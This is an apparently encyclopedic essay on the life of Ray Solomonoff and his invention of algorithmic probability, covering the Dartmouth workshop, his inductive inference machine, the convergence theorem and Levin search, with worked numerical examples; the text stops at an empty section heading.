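# Ray Solomonoff: life, work and the discovery of algorithmic probability

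## Education, early jobs and the Dartmouth workshop, 1926–1956

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) was an American researcher trained in physics. In 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a general mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, call him the first inventor of some of the fundamental ideas of algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a computer program can describe an object. He was also among the few people who stayed for the whole 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name.

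### Cleveland, the Navy and Chicago

Solomonoff's parents were Jewish emigrants from the Russian Empire who met in New York and moved to Cleveland, Ohio, in 1924, two years before his birth. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, by his wife Grace Solomonoff (2026), is the fullest account of his life and describes a boy with a laboratory in the cellar and a secret hole in the wall to let out the smoke. By 1942, at about sixteen, he wanted to know whether there was a general technique for solving all mathematical problems and a general method by which scientists could discover all scientific truths. This wording comes from his 1997 memoir, so it may not be exactly how he saw his goal as a teenager. A letter from 1950 gives the memoir some support, because in it he called cybernetics, then the usual name for the study of thinking machines, his chief scientific interest of the past four or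 five years.

He joined the Navy in November 1944, trained in radio and then taught it, and in 1946 entered the University of Chicago on the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education. The sources disagree about when he finished. Gács and Vitányi date his physics studies to 1946–1950, and the Lifeboat Foundation dates his master's degree to 1950, but Grace Solomonoff's obituary *Ray Solomonoff (1926-2009)* (2010) dates it to 1951. A paper he published in 1951 lists a Chicago address, which is consistent with the later date but doesn't prove it.

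Sources also differ on Solomonoff's connection to Enrico Fermi, the nuclear physicist. Gács and Vitányi write that Solomonoff recalled Fermi's lectures. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, writes that Fermi's students taught him from a compendium of Fermi's notes, some of them titled "Unclear Notes". Both could be true, but Grace Solomonoff's account is more specific, and she keeps Ray's papers.

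### Carnap and the problem of induction

Solomonoff's most important teacher was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap was working on inductive inference, which uses past data to predict what comes next or to judge which explanation is likely. Unlike deduction from true premises, induction never gives certainty, and Carnap wanted to know whether logic could at least determine how probable an inductive conclusion is.

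Solomonoff later summarised Carnap's approach in *Notes on Scientific Method*. Carnap represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols. With *d* kinds of symbol and strings of length *n*, there are *d*ⁿ possible universes. Carnap postulated a function P that gives every string a probability. If an observer has seen *x* so far, the probability that *y* comes next is P(*xy*)/P(*x*). Carnap felt that scientific laws were, strictly speaking, unnecessary, because this function was all that science needed.

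Whether an observer can learn from experience depends on the probability function, as a small example shows. There are eight possible strings of three binary symbols, each representing a universe. If each has probability 1/8, the chance of a third 1 is still 1/2 after the observer sees 11, so the observer has learned nothing. If 000 and 111 instead have probability 1/4 each and the other six strings 1/12 each, the chance of a third 1 after 11 is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4. The observer learns from experience in the second case because the function gives a higher probability to uniform universes from the outset.

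Statisticians call such a starting value a prior probability: the probability given to a hypothesis before the data are taken into account. Bayes's rule says how to revise it. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

The revised probability of H is its prior probability, multiplied by the probability of the data if H is true and divided by the overall probability of the data. In Carnap's scheme, each complete string is a hypothesis, and an observation rules out every string that disagrees with it. The rule works for any prior, which is its weakness as a theory of science, because two people with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same data. Carnap hoped to derive the prior from logic.

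Carnap's first function was very simple and could deal only with the regularities of a Bernoulli sequence, such as the tosses of a biased coin, where only the frequency of each symbol matters. It could not pick up the alternating pattern in 01010101. Carnap regarded the function as a beginning, but his programme also required a choice of language for describing the universe, and he never found a satisfactory one.

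Solomonoff met a related puzzle in the information theory that Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published in 1948. In Shannon's theory, the less likely a message is, the more information it carries. Solomonoff wondered whether one could work in the other direction, by finding the fewest bits that will store a body of data and calculating a probability from that number. But a definition chosen for the purpose can reduce any string to one bit.

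### Networks, analog computers and Turing machines

Solomonoff's first publications were three papers, published between 1950 and 1952, on randomly connected networks as models of nerve cells. He wrote the first two with Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who taught him at Chicago, and the last alone. In *Connectivity of random nets*, Solomonoff and Rapoport (1951) calculated what they called weak connectivity, in effect the share of the net that a signal starting at one cell can be expected to reach. They also interpreted it as the largest expected spread of an epidemic under certain conditions.

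The modern textbook derivation uses *a* for the average number of outgoing fibres per cell and γ for the share of cells that the signal reaches. In a very large net, the signal misses a cell only if no fibre from the reached cells lands on it, which happens with probability e^(−*a*γ). So γ = 1 − e^(−*a*γ). When *a* is 1 or less, the only solution is γ = 0 and the signal dies out. Above 1, a second solution appears and rises quickly as *a* increases. At *a* = 2 it is about 0.8, the figure that Solomonoff and Rapoport reached by an approximation method.

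Rapoport had already published on cycles in random nets in 1948, so the Lifeboat Foundation's biography is slightly generous in repeating a common description of the three papers as the earliest statistical analysis of networks. Still, the 1951 result came eight years before Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi began the papers that made random graphs a branch of mathematics.

After Chicago, Solomonoff supported himself until 1958 with half-time jobs in the electronics industry. Gács and Vitányi report that in these jobs he did mathematics and physics and designed analog computers, which represent numbers by continuously varying quantities such as voltages. One employer was Technical Research Group in New York. It is unclear when he left the city. According to the 2010 obituary, he moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1954, yet in December 1956 he was still writing letters from the company's address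 on Union Square. The 2026 biography says only that he often visited Cambridge in these years, which fits the letters better.

Solomonoff made the visits because of Marvin Minsky, whom he met at a conference in 1952 and who became a lifelong friend. Minsky was then trying to make neural networks learn. He and John McCarthy, another young mathematician, introduced Solomonoff to the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing had described in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. An ordinary Turing machine does a single job, but a universal one can do the job of any other by reading a description of that machine from its tape and imitating it step by step. It is an idealised computer that can run any program. Turing also proved that no general procedure can tell, for every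 program, whether it will ever stop.

Until then, Solomonoff had a poor grasp of formal logic and of Kurt Gödel's theorems on its limits. He wrote that seeing them restated as facts about machines was "a real revelation". It also gave him a precise way to talk about descriptions, which Carnap's strings had lacked, but he did not connect the two for several more years.

### The Dartmouth summer

In September 1955 McCarthy, by then an assistant professor at Dartmouth, joined Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM in asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study by ten people. McCarthy named the subject "artificial intelligence", partly to keep clear of cybernetics and its assertive founder, Norbert Wiener. Minsky recommended Solomonoff to the other organisers as a "best buy", on the ground that he incessantly filled notebooks with his own and other people's ideas and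 could more or less write up the project by attending it. The foundation gave about half the money. (The 2026 biography names the Ford Foundation as the funder, but the surviving letters are Rockefeller's.)

The Dartmouth workshop lasted roughly eight weeks, from about June 18 to August 17, 1956, according to notes made at the time and used in Grace Solomonoff's history of the event. Other histories often give its length as six weeks. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people, but most came briefly, and three to eight attended on a typical day. Only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout. Solomonoff wrote 175 pages on induction that summer, gave two talks, and circulated a report dated August 14.

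### An Inductive Inference Machine

Solomonoff (1956), in *An Inductive Inference Machine*, describes a machine that learns to do arithmetic from correctly worked examples. It existed only on paper, and he worked out its behaviour by hand. Each example is a grid of seven rows and ten columns, mostly blank, with a few symbols in it:

```
= 1 0 0 1        ~ 0 1 0 1
  1 0 0 1          1 0 1 0
```

A person soon sees that "=" means "copy the top row" and "~" means "swap the 0s and 1s". The machine starts without either rule and then has to fill in a missing symbol in a grid.

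The machine's basic tool is the n-gram, a small pattern of *n* symbols in fixed positions relative to one another. When one of the symbols is treated as the prediction, the pattern becomes a rule, such as "below a 1 there is a 1". The machine uses a rule only while it is consistent, meaning no example has contradicted it.

Checking a rule is routine. Finding rules worth checking is hard, and Solomonoff thought the critical problem in all problem solving was how to combine methods that have worked into new ones to try. The machine does it with two kinds of building block: ordered collections of patterns, and layouts that say where to put the patterns relative to one another. Each block has a utility, a score that rises when rules built from it prove useful. A new rule gets an initial score *U*₀ from the scores of its parts, and experience gradually takes over:

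*U* = (*C* + *W* × *U*₀) / (τ + *W*)

Here τ is the number of gaps the machine has met so far, *C* is the number of them to which the rule applied, and *W* is the weight given to the initial estimate, *U*₀. Before the machine has met any gaps, *U* equals *U*₀. After a great many, *U* approaches *C*/τ, the observed fraction of gaps to which the rule applied. *U*₀ acts as a prior based on what the machine has already learned.

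Solomonoff traced the machine through a sequence of twenty problems. The first five use "=", and the machine uses two-symbol rules such as "below a 1 there is a 1". On the third, two surviving rules contradict each other and the machine has no basis for choosing between them, so it gives no answer. The next items are four worked examples of "~", followed by a "~" problem with a gap. Every two-symbol rule now has a counter-example, so the machine searches three-symbol patterns. It finds one that works: next to the sign "~", the symbol above a 1 is a 0. The parts of that rule, including the pair "0 above 1" and the side-by-side layout, gain in utility.

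The twelfth problem shows the reuse:

```
~ 1 □ 0 1
  0 1 1 0
```

The gap is one column further from the sign, so the old rule does not cover it. The machine tries layouts similar to the one that worked before, finds the same layout with a space in the middle, puts the same pair into it and correctly answers 0.

The machine does less well on later problems. Solomonoff would have liked it to connect "~" with swapping by the fifteenth problem. Instead, it gets the correct answer with a simpler rule that doesn't use "~": if the neighbouring column has a 1 over a 0, or a 0 over a 1, then a 1 in the top row of this column has a 0 below it. The seventeenth problem introduces the Boolean sum (1 if either digit above is 1) without a worked example. The machine answers 1 where the right digit is 0, and Solomonoff doesn't mention the mistake in his commentary.

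These cases explain why he cared about the order of the examples. The machine always takes the simplest rule that fits, so it will learn what "~" means only when it meets problems that nothing simpler can solve. Because it searches exhaustively, starting with the rules that have the highest initial scores, it finds a rule built from familiar parts early but may take far too long to reach one built from scratch. Solomonoff called a series of examples a training sequence. A good one goes from easy to hard in steps small enough that each lesson supplies parts for the next. He thought the same analysis might help in teaching children, since teachers paid little conscious attention to the size of the "logical jumps" they asked for.

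Solomonoff planned for the machine to progress from subtraction through algebra and calculus to proving theorems and translating English into logical form. But he was not sure it could learn even ordinary addition unless the examples showed the carried digits, and he admitted that one wrong example could destroy much of its ability to predict. As a remedy, he planned a later version that would answer with probabilities. The 2010 obituary describes the machine as learning "unsupervised", which is misleading in today's vocabulary because every lesson consisted of correctly worked answers.

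At the first talk, Shannon suggested simulating the machine by hand. McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches would take, and the evidence from the twenty problems supports that concern.

### McCarthy's old house, and the logic programs

In his talk that summer, McCarthy argued that every mathematical problem amounts to running a machine in reverse: given a machine M and a desired output *s*, find an input *p* such that M(*p*) = *s*. Solomonoff asked him about induction, and in particular how to continue a long sequence of symbols describing events in the real world. The next day, McCarthy asked him to imagine wandering through an old house and opening a door to find a computer printing out that sequence. When the computer reached the end of the known symbols and was about to print the next one, McCarthy asked, wouldn't you bet that it would be correct?

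Gács and Vitányi say that the participants took the idea no further, which may be true of the group as a whole. But Solomonoff wrote a long note on it at the time, cited in Grace Solomonoff's Dartmouth history, and commented that the idea "may, indeed, work". McCarthy's story replaces a question about the future with one about which program is producing the data, which does have the form M(*p*) = *s*. It leaves out what to do when many different programs would print the same symbols and then disagree about the next one.

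Most of the others at Dartmouth were working on deduction. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Tech had, with J.C. Shaw, written Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It rearranged symbols to reach a known goal, using rules of thumb to narrow the search. Solomonoff's machine also handled symbols, but it had to work out the rules from examples, and he wanted one set of methods for every subject. He expected that a machine that had gradually learned to prove theorems would need nothing extra to learn chess. He complained in his notes that colleagues focused too much on the peculiar difficulties of single problems, but he conceded that they might eventually invent a thinking machine just by working on "more and more interesting special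 problems". They were ahead in the short run, since Logic Theorist was a working program and his machine was not. Simon later remembered the report as "a very imaginative proposal" but took nothing from it.

Minsky took a good deal from Solomonoff's work. In a 2010 tribute he wrote that his theories of learning in neural networks had never seemed likely to lead to high-level ideas, and that Solomonoff's symbolic scheme "completely replaced my older approach". He told the story differently in a January 2011 recording for Web of Stories, *Why I changed from bottom-up to top-down thinking*. There he said the decisive insight was that the best prediction comes from the simplest Turing machine that produces the data, and he was unsure whether to date it to 1954 or 1956. That principle does not appear in Solomonoff's 1956 Dartmouth report, and Minsky seems to have confused the report with the theory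 Solomonoff published four years later. At a round-table discussion, also in 2011, he credited the report itself, "full of these little N-grams". Minsky repeatedly said that he gave up neural networks under Solomonoff's influence, and there is no obvious reason to doubt him. Historians usually credit Newell and Simon with the field's turn to symbols, and Grace Solomonoff agrees that they had by far the greater influence.

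McCarthy meant to present the report at a symposium on information theory at MIT that September but missed the deadline, and only a much shorter version was published, in 1957. Copies of the full report still circulated at the symposium. Calvin Mooers, who ran a small information-retrieval firm called Zator Company, read one and soon offered Solomonoff a job.

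## The discovery of algorithmic probability, 1956–1978

Mooers offered Solomonoff a programme of "purely speculative thinking" about inductive machines. In a letter quoted by Grace Solomonoff, he explained that the money would come from an interest in information retrieval, but he wanted the thinking "untrammeled". Solomonoff joined Zator Company full time in about 1958. Gács and Vitányi describe it as a small company with rooms on Mount Auburn Street in Cambridge and a staff of Mooers, his wife, Solomonoff and a secretary, plus visitors such as Minsky. Its funding was mainly military, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for Solomonoff's work on induction. The company changed its name to Rockford Research in the early 1960s and foundered after the government ended defence funding of civilian research in 1968.

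Solomonoff described these years in a memoir, *The Discovery of Algorithmic Probability*, which appeared as a conference paper in 1995 and as a journal article in 1997. In it he compared the discovery to that of the double helix, "but with fewer people involved and relatively little political skullduggery". The memoir is the main first-hand account, and Grace Solomonoff reproduces long passages from it. Solomonoff wrote it some 35 years after the discovery, so it may make his progress seem more direct than it seemed at the time.

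By 1956 Solomonoff had most of the ideas he needed for algorithmic probability: Carnap's scheme, the Turing machine, and the puzzle of how to store data in the fewest bits, which he called the information packing problem. Carnap's scheme still needed a convincing prior.

### From grammars to programs

Another part came from Noam Chomsky, a linguist who spoke at the 1956 MIT symposium. Chomsky described a language by a grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols until a sentence results. For example, a grammar might have rules that let S become either ab or aSb. Starting from S, these rules generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, but never abab.

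Such a grammar only separates sentences from non-sentences. At Zator, Solomonoff made grammars probabilistic. If each of the two rules has probability 1/2, then ab has probability 1/2, aabb has 1/4 and aaabbb has 1/8.

A grammar with probabilities can serve as a hypothesis about data. Bayes's rule can compare the grammars that might have produced a set of sentences, provided each grammar has a prior. If all the priors are equal, the most probable grammar is one that just lists the sentences already seen and predicts nothing new. A prior that falls as grammars get longer corrects this, because a long list of sentences takes far more space than two rules. Grace Solomonoff calls the probabilistic language the breakthrough Ray needed. The remaining step was to replace grammars of this type, which can express only some patterns, with programs for a universal Turing machine, which can express any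 computable pattern.

### The reports of 1960 and the papers of 1964

Zator issued *A Preliminary Report on a General Theory of Inductive Inference* in February 1960 and a revised version in November. The report's only reference is Carnap's book on probability. The Air Force sent the report to every contractor with even a vague interest in the subject. Solomonoff also described his results that year at a conference at Caltech, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*.

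Solomonoff treated every inference problem as one of continuing a long string of symbols. He first proposed giving the string a prior probability of 2^(−*N*), where *N* is the number of digits in the shortest binary input that makes a general-purpose computer print it. This is the chance of getting that input from *N* tosses of a fair coin. He then objected to his own rule because, if several inputs produce the same string, each deserves some weight.

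Solomonoff's weights added up to infinity. There are 2^*n* binary strings of length *n*, so if each has weight 2^(−*n*), every length adds 1 to the total. He worked around this by multiplying the weight of each string of length *n* by (1 − ε)^*n*, where ε is a small positive number, which makes the sum finite. Counting only the shortest input causes a different problem, because every probability, and every ratio of two probabilities, is then a power of two. The rule can therefore never predict something with probability 2/3.

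In 1964 Solomonoff published a two-part journal article, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*. Part I set out four models of induction, and Solomonoff thought it likely that the first was equivalent to the other three. One model weights a string by the lengths of the inputs that produce it. Another combines the predictions of all computable probability rules. Gács and Vitányi find the model that combines predictions tentative and overly complex, but add that Levin's later work vindicated the idea behind it. Part II applied the formulas to biased coins and probabilistic grammars, with calculations but no rigorous results.

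Solomonoff was frank about the weak spots in his theory. He thought one of his main equations "likely to be correct or almost correct", and advised that if it proved meaningless or inconsistent, it should be replaced with something that preserved his other methods. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, remark that one can easily imagine how mathematicians reacted to such passages.

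### The formula

The cleaner version of algorithmic probability in use today comes from Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Levin heard about Solomonoff's work from Kolmogorov and found its informal style hard to follow, but by 1971 he had his own rigorous framework.

His machine reads its input one bit at a time, with no marker to show where the input ends, and never takes back a symbol it has printed. Feed a universal machine of this type with random bits. The algorithmic probability of a string *x* is the chance that the output begins with *x*:

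M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

The sum runs over the minimal programs *p* for *x*, and |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. A program is minimal if it makes the machine print *x* but would not with its last bit removed. No minimal program for *x* is the beginning of another, so a run of coin tosses can match at most one of them, and the sum can't exceed 1. This definition avoids the infinite total without an added correction. The probability that *y* follows *x* is M(*xy*)/M(*x*), the same ratio that Carnap used.

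Suppose that exactly three minimal programs print *x*, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits. Then

M(*x*) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16.

Without reading any more input, the 3-bit program and one of the 5-bit programs print 0 next, and the other 5-bit program prints 1. So M(*x*0) is 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, and the probability that 0 comes next is 5/32 divided by 3/16, which is 5/6. A forecaster who used only the shortest program would give 0 a probability of 1.

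When programs disagree about the next symbol, the formula counts all of them and gives shorter ones more weight, a rule missing from McCarthy's story of the old house. The formula thus combines Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, with the principle of keeping every explanation that fits, which writers on the subject trace to Epicurus.

The extra programs usually have a limited effect on the total. Gács and Vitányi give a result showing that −log₂ M(*x*) is never more than the length of the shortest program, and is less by at most about twice the logarithm of that length. In the example, −log₂ M(*x*) is 2.4 and the shortest program is 3 bits long.

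### The choice of machine

A program that is short on one computer may be long on another, so M depends on the machine. Solomonoff addressed this in 1960 with the invariance theorem. A universal machine U can imitate any other machine T if its input begins with a description of T, which takes *k* bits. U can then print from *n* + *k* bits whatever T prints from *n* bits. For every string, the shortest description on U is therefore at most *k* bits longer than on T, and M on U is at least 2^(−*k*) times M on T. If T is also universal, the same argument works in reverse with a different constant.

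The theorem also addresses the packing problem. One can still build a machine that prints the whole of *Hamlet* from the input 1, but the machine itself must then contain the text. To imitate it, an ordinary computer would need a description of the machine that includes the text, so *k* is very large.

Gács and Vitányi consider machine dependence the objection that Solomonoff handled most successfully in the report. The constant can still matter greatly. A difference of 100 bits is trivial for a description of a million bits, but it allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of 2^100, enough to outweigh the evidence from a small body of data. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a philosophical assessment of the theory, Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, two machines can be chosen to give any ratio between the probabilities they assign it. The theorem also does not guarantee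 that two machines will eventually make the same predictions on every sequence.

Solomonoff came to defend the prior's dependence on the choice of machine. In the abstract of his 2003 Kolmogorov Lecture, included in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he rejected the common idea that one universal distribution would serve for all problems, and held that good predictions usually require a different one for each domain. One of his last papers, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, lists subjectivity among the features of the theory that help in building a problem-solving machine. On this view, people use the choice of machine to express what they already know. That is a sensible way to use the theory, but it gives up Carnap's hope that logic alone would fix the prior.

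### The convergence theorem

The best argument for the formula is a theorem Solomonoff proved about its errors. If the data come from any random source μ whose probabilities a program can calculate, the predictions from M approach μ's true probabilities.

The proof starts from a property that Levin had established, called dominance. Since the universal machine can imitate a machine that generates data according to μ, there is a constant C such that M(*x*) ≥ C × μ(*x*) for every string *x*. If the shortest program for μ has K bits, C is roughly 2^(−K). It follows that ln(μ(*x*)/M(*x*)) can never exceed −ln C, however long *x* becomes. This logarithm is a sum with one term per symbol, and each term compares the probability that μ gave the symbol with the probability from M. For binary data, the expected value of each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities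 of a 1. Adding up the terms gives

total expected squared error ≤ −½ ln C,

which is about 0.35 K.

For a source with a 100-bit program, the bound is about 35 for the entire infinite sequence. An error of 0.1 in a predicted probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of errors of at least 0.1 is at most about 3,500. The theorem does not establish when these errors will occur, and for a complicated source the bound may be too large to be useful in practice. The theorem also gives no guarantee if the source is incomputable.

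Gács and Vitányi illustrate its generality with a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The probability that M assigns to the correct next digit approaches 1 for the digits of π and 1/2 for the random digits, even though the sequence's two-part structure isn't specified in advance.

The proof is usually dated to 1968, but Solomonoff had already written in a 1967 report that his theories gave correct probabilities for sufficiently long sequences. In the same report he found the four models of 1964 effectively equivalent, "at varying levels of rigor". He did not publish the theorem with its error bound until 1978, in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems*.

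Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes the achievement as a partial solution to the old problem of finding a valid prior, because one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. Whether it also vindicates Occam's razor is less clear. Sterkenburg argues that the convergence proof depends on dominance and that simplicity adds nothing to it. One can define the same family of universal distributions without fair coins, and program length then determines the weights less neatly. He is right about convergence. Simplicity does affect the bound, which is smaller for sources with short programs, but any weighting of infinitely many sources has to favour some over others.

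### Programs that stop printing

In Levin's version, the probabilities of the next bit can add up to less than one, which bothered Solomonoff. This happens because some programs print *x* and then run forever without printing anything else. Adding a 4-bit program of this type to the earlier example raises M(*x*) from 3/16 to 1/4 but leaves M(*x*0) at 5/32 and M(*x*1) at 1/32. The predictions are then 5/8 for 0 and 1/8 for 1, and the remaining 1/4 goes to neither. Mathematicians call a function with this property a semimeasure.

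Solomonoff wanted proper probabilities, so he normalised the two predictions by dividing each by their sum, which restores 5/6 and 1/6. Levin and the logician Robert Solovay disagreed with him in a long technical argument. M can be approximated from below by a program whose estimates only rise, and normalising destroys this property. In about 1992, Solovay proved that every way of turning M into a proper measure changes some relative probabilities by more than any constant factor.

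Solomonoff answered in 2008 by bounding the missing probability. If a computable source with a K-bit description generates the data, the expected total of the missing probabilities over all predictions is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69 K. The distortions Solovay found therefore become rare as the data accumulate. Gács and Vitányi think normalisation makes the theory less elegant but see no strong argument against using it for prediction. Sterkenburg objects that once one accepts a normalised measure that is so hard to compute, it is unclear why one shouldn't simply average over all measures at that level of difficulty.

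### Incomputability

Both forms of M are incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate them exactly, however long it runs. Calculating M(*x*) requires knowing which programs eventually print *x*, and by Turing's result on halting, no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that will never print it. Running more programs for longer gives a rising estimate of M(*x*). A prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it may go up or down as the search continues, and nobody can tell how far it is from the exact value.

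Solomonoff's reply to the objection that algorithmic probability is incomputable was "It's not a bug, it's a feature!" He argued that any computable method ignores some patterns entirely, and that its users may not notice. An argument published against Carnap in 1963 by the philosopher Hilary Putnam supports him. For any computable predictor, a program can build a string one symbol at a time, always writing a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The string therefore has a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable pattern must therefore be incomputable.

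Solomonoff wrote in 2009 that the incomputability of algorithmic probability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". He proposed a series of approximations that search for programs within limited time and memory. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, treat other principles of induction as computable approximations to his method. Jorma Rissanen said that he had built on Solomonoff's work in inventing minimum description length, a practical method that chooses the statistical model giving the shortest combined description of model and data.

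This stronger claim is harder to defend. Putnam's argument applies to every computable approximation, so each one loses the guarantee that made M attractive. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to M for some choice of universal machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate M has little content. He also reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth, who argues that two defenses of M don't work together. Defenders answer the objection that M is incomputable by pointing to approximations, and the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by pointing to convergence in the long run, but two approximations need not converge on the same predictions.

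Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, nonetheless argue for Solomonoff's framework on the basis of its theoretical results, and in the memoir Solomonoff called algorithmic probability "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems. The criticism does not affect the convergence theorem, which concerns the ideal predictor, but it does mean that trust in a practical approximation must be justified by the approximation's own results.

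### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin

The length of the shortest program that produces a string is now called Kolmogorov complexity, although Solomonoff published the idea first. Kolmogorov published it in 1965, with the invariance theorem. He was interested in how much information a single object contains and in what makes it random, whereas Solomonoff needed description lengths only as a step towards prediction. Gregory Chaitin, an American mathematician who also worked on randomness, was the third to invent the idea. According to Gács and Vitányi, his 1969 paper gives a proper definition at the end.

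Kolmogorov openly acknowledged Solomonoff. He wrote that he had reached similar conclusions in 1963–1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work, and he described the two discoveries as independent and simultaneous. "Simultaneous" slightly overstates his claim, since Solomonoff's reports date from 1960. Gács and Vitányi say that Kolmogorov began lecturing on the subject in Moscow in about 1960, but his own later date is probably safer. In a 1971 abstract he credited the invariance result to "Solomonoff, Kolmogorov", in that order, but dated it to 1964–1965, again overlooking the 1960 reports.

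Solomonoff's work received little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite it, from 1965 according to Semenov and colleagues and from 1968 according to Gács and Vitányi. Minsky had mentioned the findings prominently at a symposium in April 1961, but when Solomonoff lectured at local universities, students fell asleep or slipped out by the side door. Semenov and colleagues say Kolmogorov's work drew more attention because he was famous and his definitions and proofs were clear. Another reason is that complexity was Kolmogorov's main subject, while in Solomonoff's early papers it is an auxiliary quantity whose definition is easy to miss. Li and Vitányi's textbook divides the credit, naming the complexity measure after Kolmogorov and the universal distribution after Solomonoff.

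## Independent research at Oxbridge Research, from 1970

The end of military funding for civilian research left Solomonoff without a job. In 1970 he founded Oxbridge Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a one-man company that remained his base for the rest of his life. Royal Holloway's page *Professor Ray Solomonoff (1926 - 2009)* dates his post at the company from 1974. Gács and Vitányi give 1970, as does Grace Solomonoff, who met him in 1969, so 1970 is probably right for the company's founding.

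It is unclear what Solomonoff lived on. Grace Solomonoff writes that Oxbridge received technology grants and was part of a group working on stock-market applications, but she names no funders or amounts. She also writes that he never had government money again after the Zator years, and had no academic or industrial support for most of his life. In the early 1970s he wired a computer by hand, and he often went to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to talk.

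He spent nine months at that laboratory as a research associate, though Gács and Vitányi don't say when. The computer scientist Wolfgang Paul invited him to Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, for the academic year 1990–1991, and the two wrote a paper on machines that build theories. He later spent a sabbatical at IDSIA, the artificial intelligence institute in Lugano, Switzerland, that Jürgen Schmidhuber ran. The best clue to its date is a photo caption in Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability*, which places him in Bioggio, near Lugano, in 2001. IDSIA's address on his papers doesn't prove he was living there at the time, because it appears on both *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, dated June 29, 2003, and a paper he finished in 2009.

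In a 1975 abstract, Solomonoff wrote that the most important open problem was making systems like his practical. No computer could run his ideal predictor, and he wanted a machine that solved problems.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin arrived in Boston in 1978 and became a friend of Solomonoff's. In 1973 he had published a theorem about problems, such as proving a mathematical statement, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Levin announced that a single search method solves every such problem as fast as the best possible method, apart from a constant factor, but he didn't print a proof. Gács and Vitányi think that Solomonoff's papers of the mid-1980s probably contain the first written proof.

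These are the problems of running a machine in reverse that McCarthy had described at Dartmouth. Solomonoff's examples included solving *x* + sin *x* = 3 and finding an expression with a given derivative. He extended the method to problems with a deadline, such as designing the cheapest rocket that meets a specification within five years. Finding a scientific theory belongs in this second group, because nobody can know whether the best theory so far is the best possible.

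Levin search, as Solomonoff used it, begins with a probability for every candidate program. The machine sets a time limit T and runs each candidate for at most T multiplied by its probability. If nothing works, it doubles T and starts again. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so a round never takes longer than T. Even a program that would run forever can use only its own share of that time.

A candidate that needs time *t* and has probability *p* will finish once T is greater than *t*/*p*. Solomonoff named this ratio the conceptual jump size, by analogy with human problem solving. A candidate that takes 10 seconds and has probability 1/1,000 has a jump size of 10,000 seconds. One that takes 2 seconds and has probability 1/10,000 has a jump size of 20,000 seconds. If T starts at 1,000 seconds and doubles each round, the first candidate initially gets 1 second and the second gets 0.1. In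 the fifth round T is 16,000 seconds, so the first candidate gets 16 seconds and finishes, while the second gets 1.6 seconds and needs another round. The first candidate takes five times as long to run but finishes in an earlier round because it is ten times more probable.

Solomonoff justified this order with a gambling house where every bet offers the same prize but the prices and the chances of winning differ. To win at the lowest expected cost, a gambler should always choose the bet with the highest chance of winning per dollar. The same reasoning applies when bets take time instead of money, with chance per dollar replaced by chance per unit of time. Suppose bet A takes time *t*_A and wins with probability *p*_A, and likewise for B. If the gambler tries A first and B only if A fails, the average time is *t*_A + (1 − *p*_A)*t*_B. The reverse order takes *t*_B + (1 − *p*_B)*t*_A on average.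 The first sum is smaller exactly when *t*_A/*p*_A is less than *t*_B/*p*_B.

He put the total search time at less than twice the solution's jump size, which is slightly optimistic for the doubling method. In the example, the five rounds can take 31,000 seconds, about three times the first candidate's jump size, and in the worst case the search can reach four times the jump size. Running all the candidates side by side avoids the extra time but needs far more memory.

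Before he met Levin, Solomonoff had used *t*/*p* as a rough estimate of how long a search would take, but he had no proof that a search could achieve it. He recalled this in his 1997 memoir, which Grace Solomonoff quotes in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*. In his working notes of January 1979, *LevinSearch79*, he wrote that the new system "looks like what I've been looking for for many years!" Directly below, he listed eight "major problems". He did not know which concepts the machine should start with, or what sequence of lessons would lead it to discover a standard statistical method such as linear regression. Real data also don't arrive in separate problems of about equal size.

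A more important assumption in the notes is Solomonoff's guess that, in the cases of interest, the right algorithm would have a probability above 2^(−10), so finding it would take about a thousand times as long as running it. But every extra bit of program length halves the probability and doubles the search time, so for a 40-bit program the factor is about a trillion. This factor is a constant in Levin's theorem because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but Gács and Vitányi conclude that it makes the method impractical in its present form.

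### Learning from solved problems

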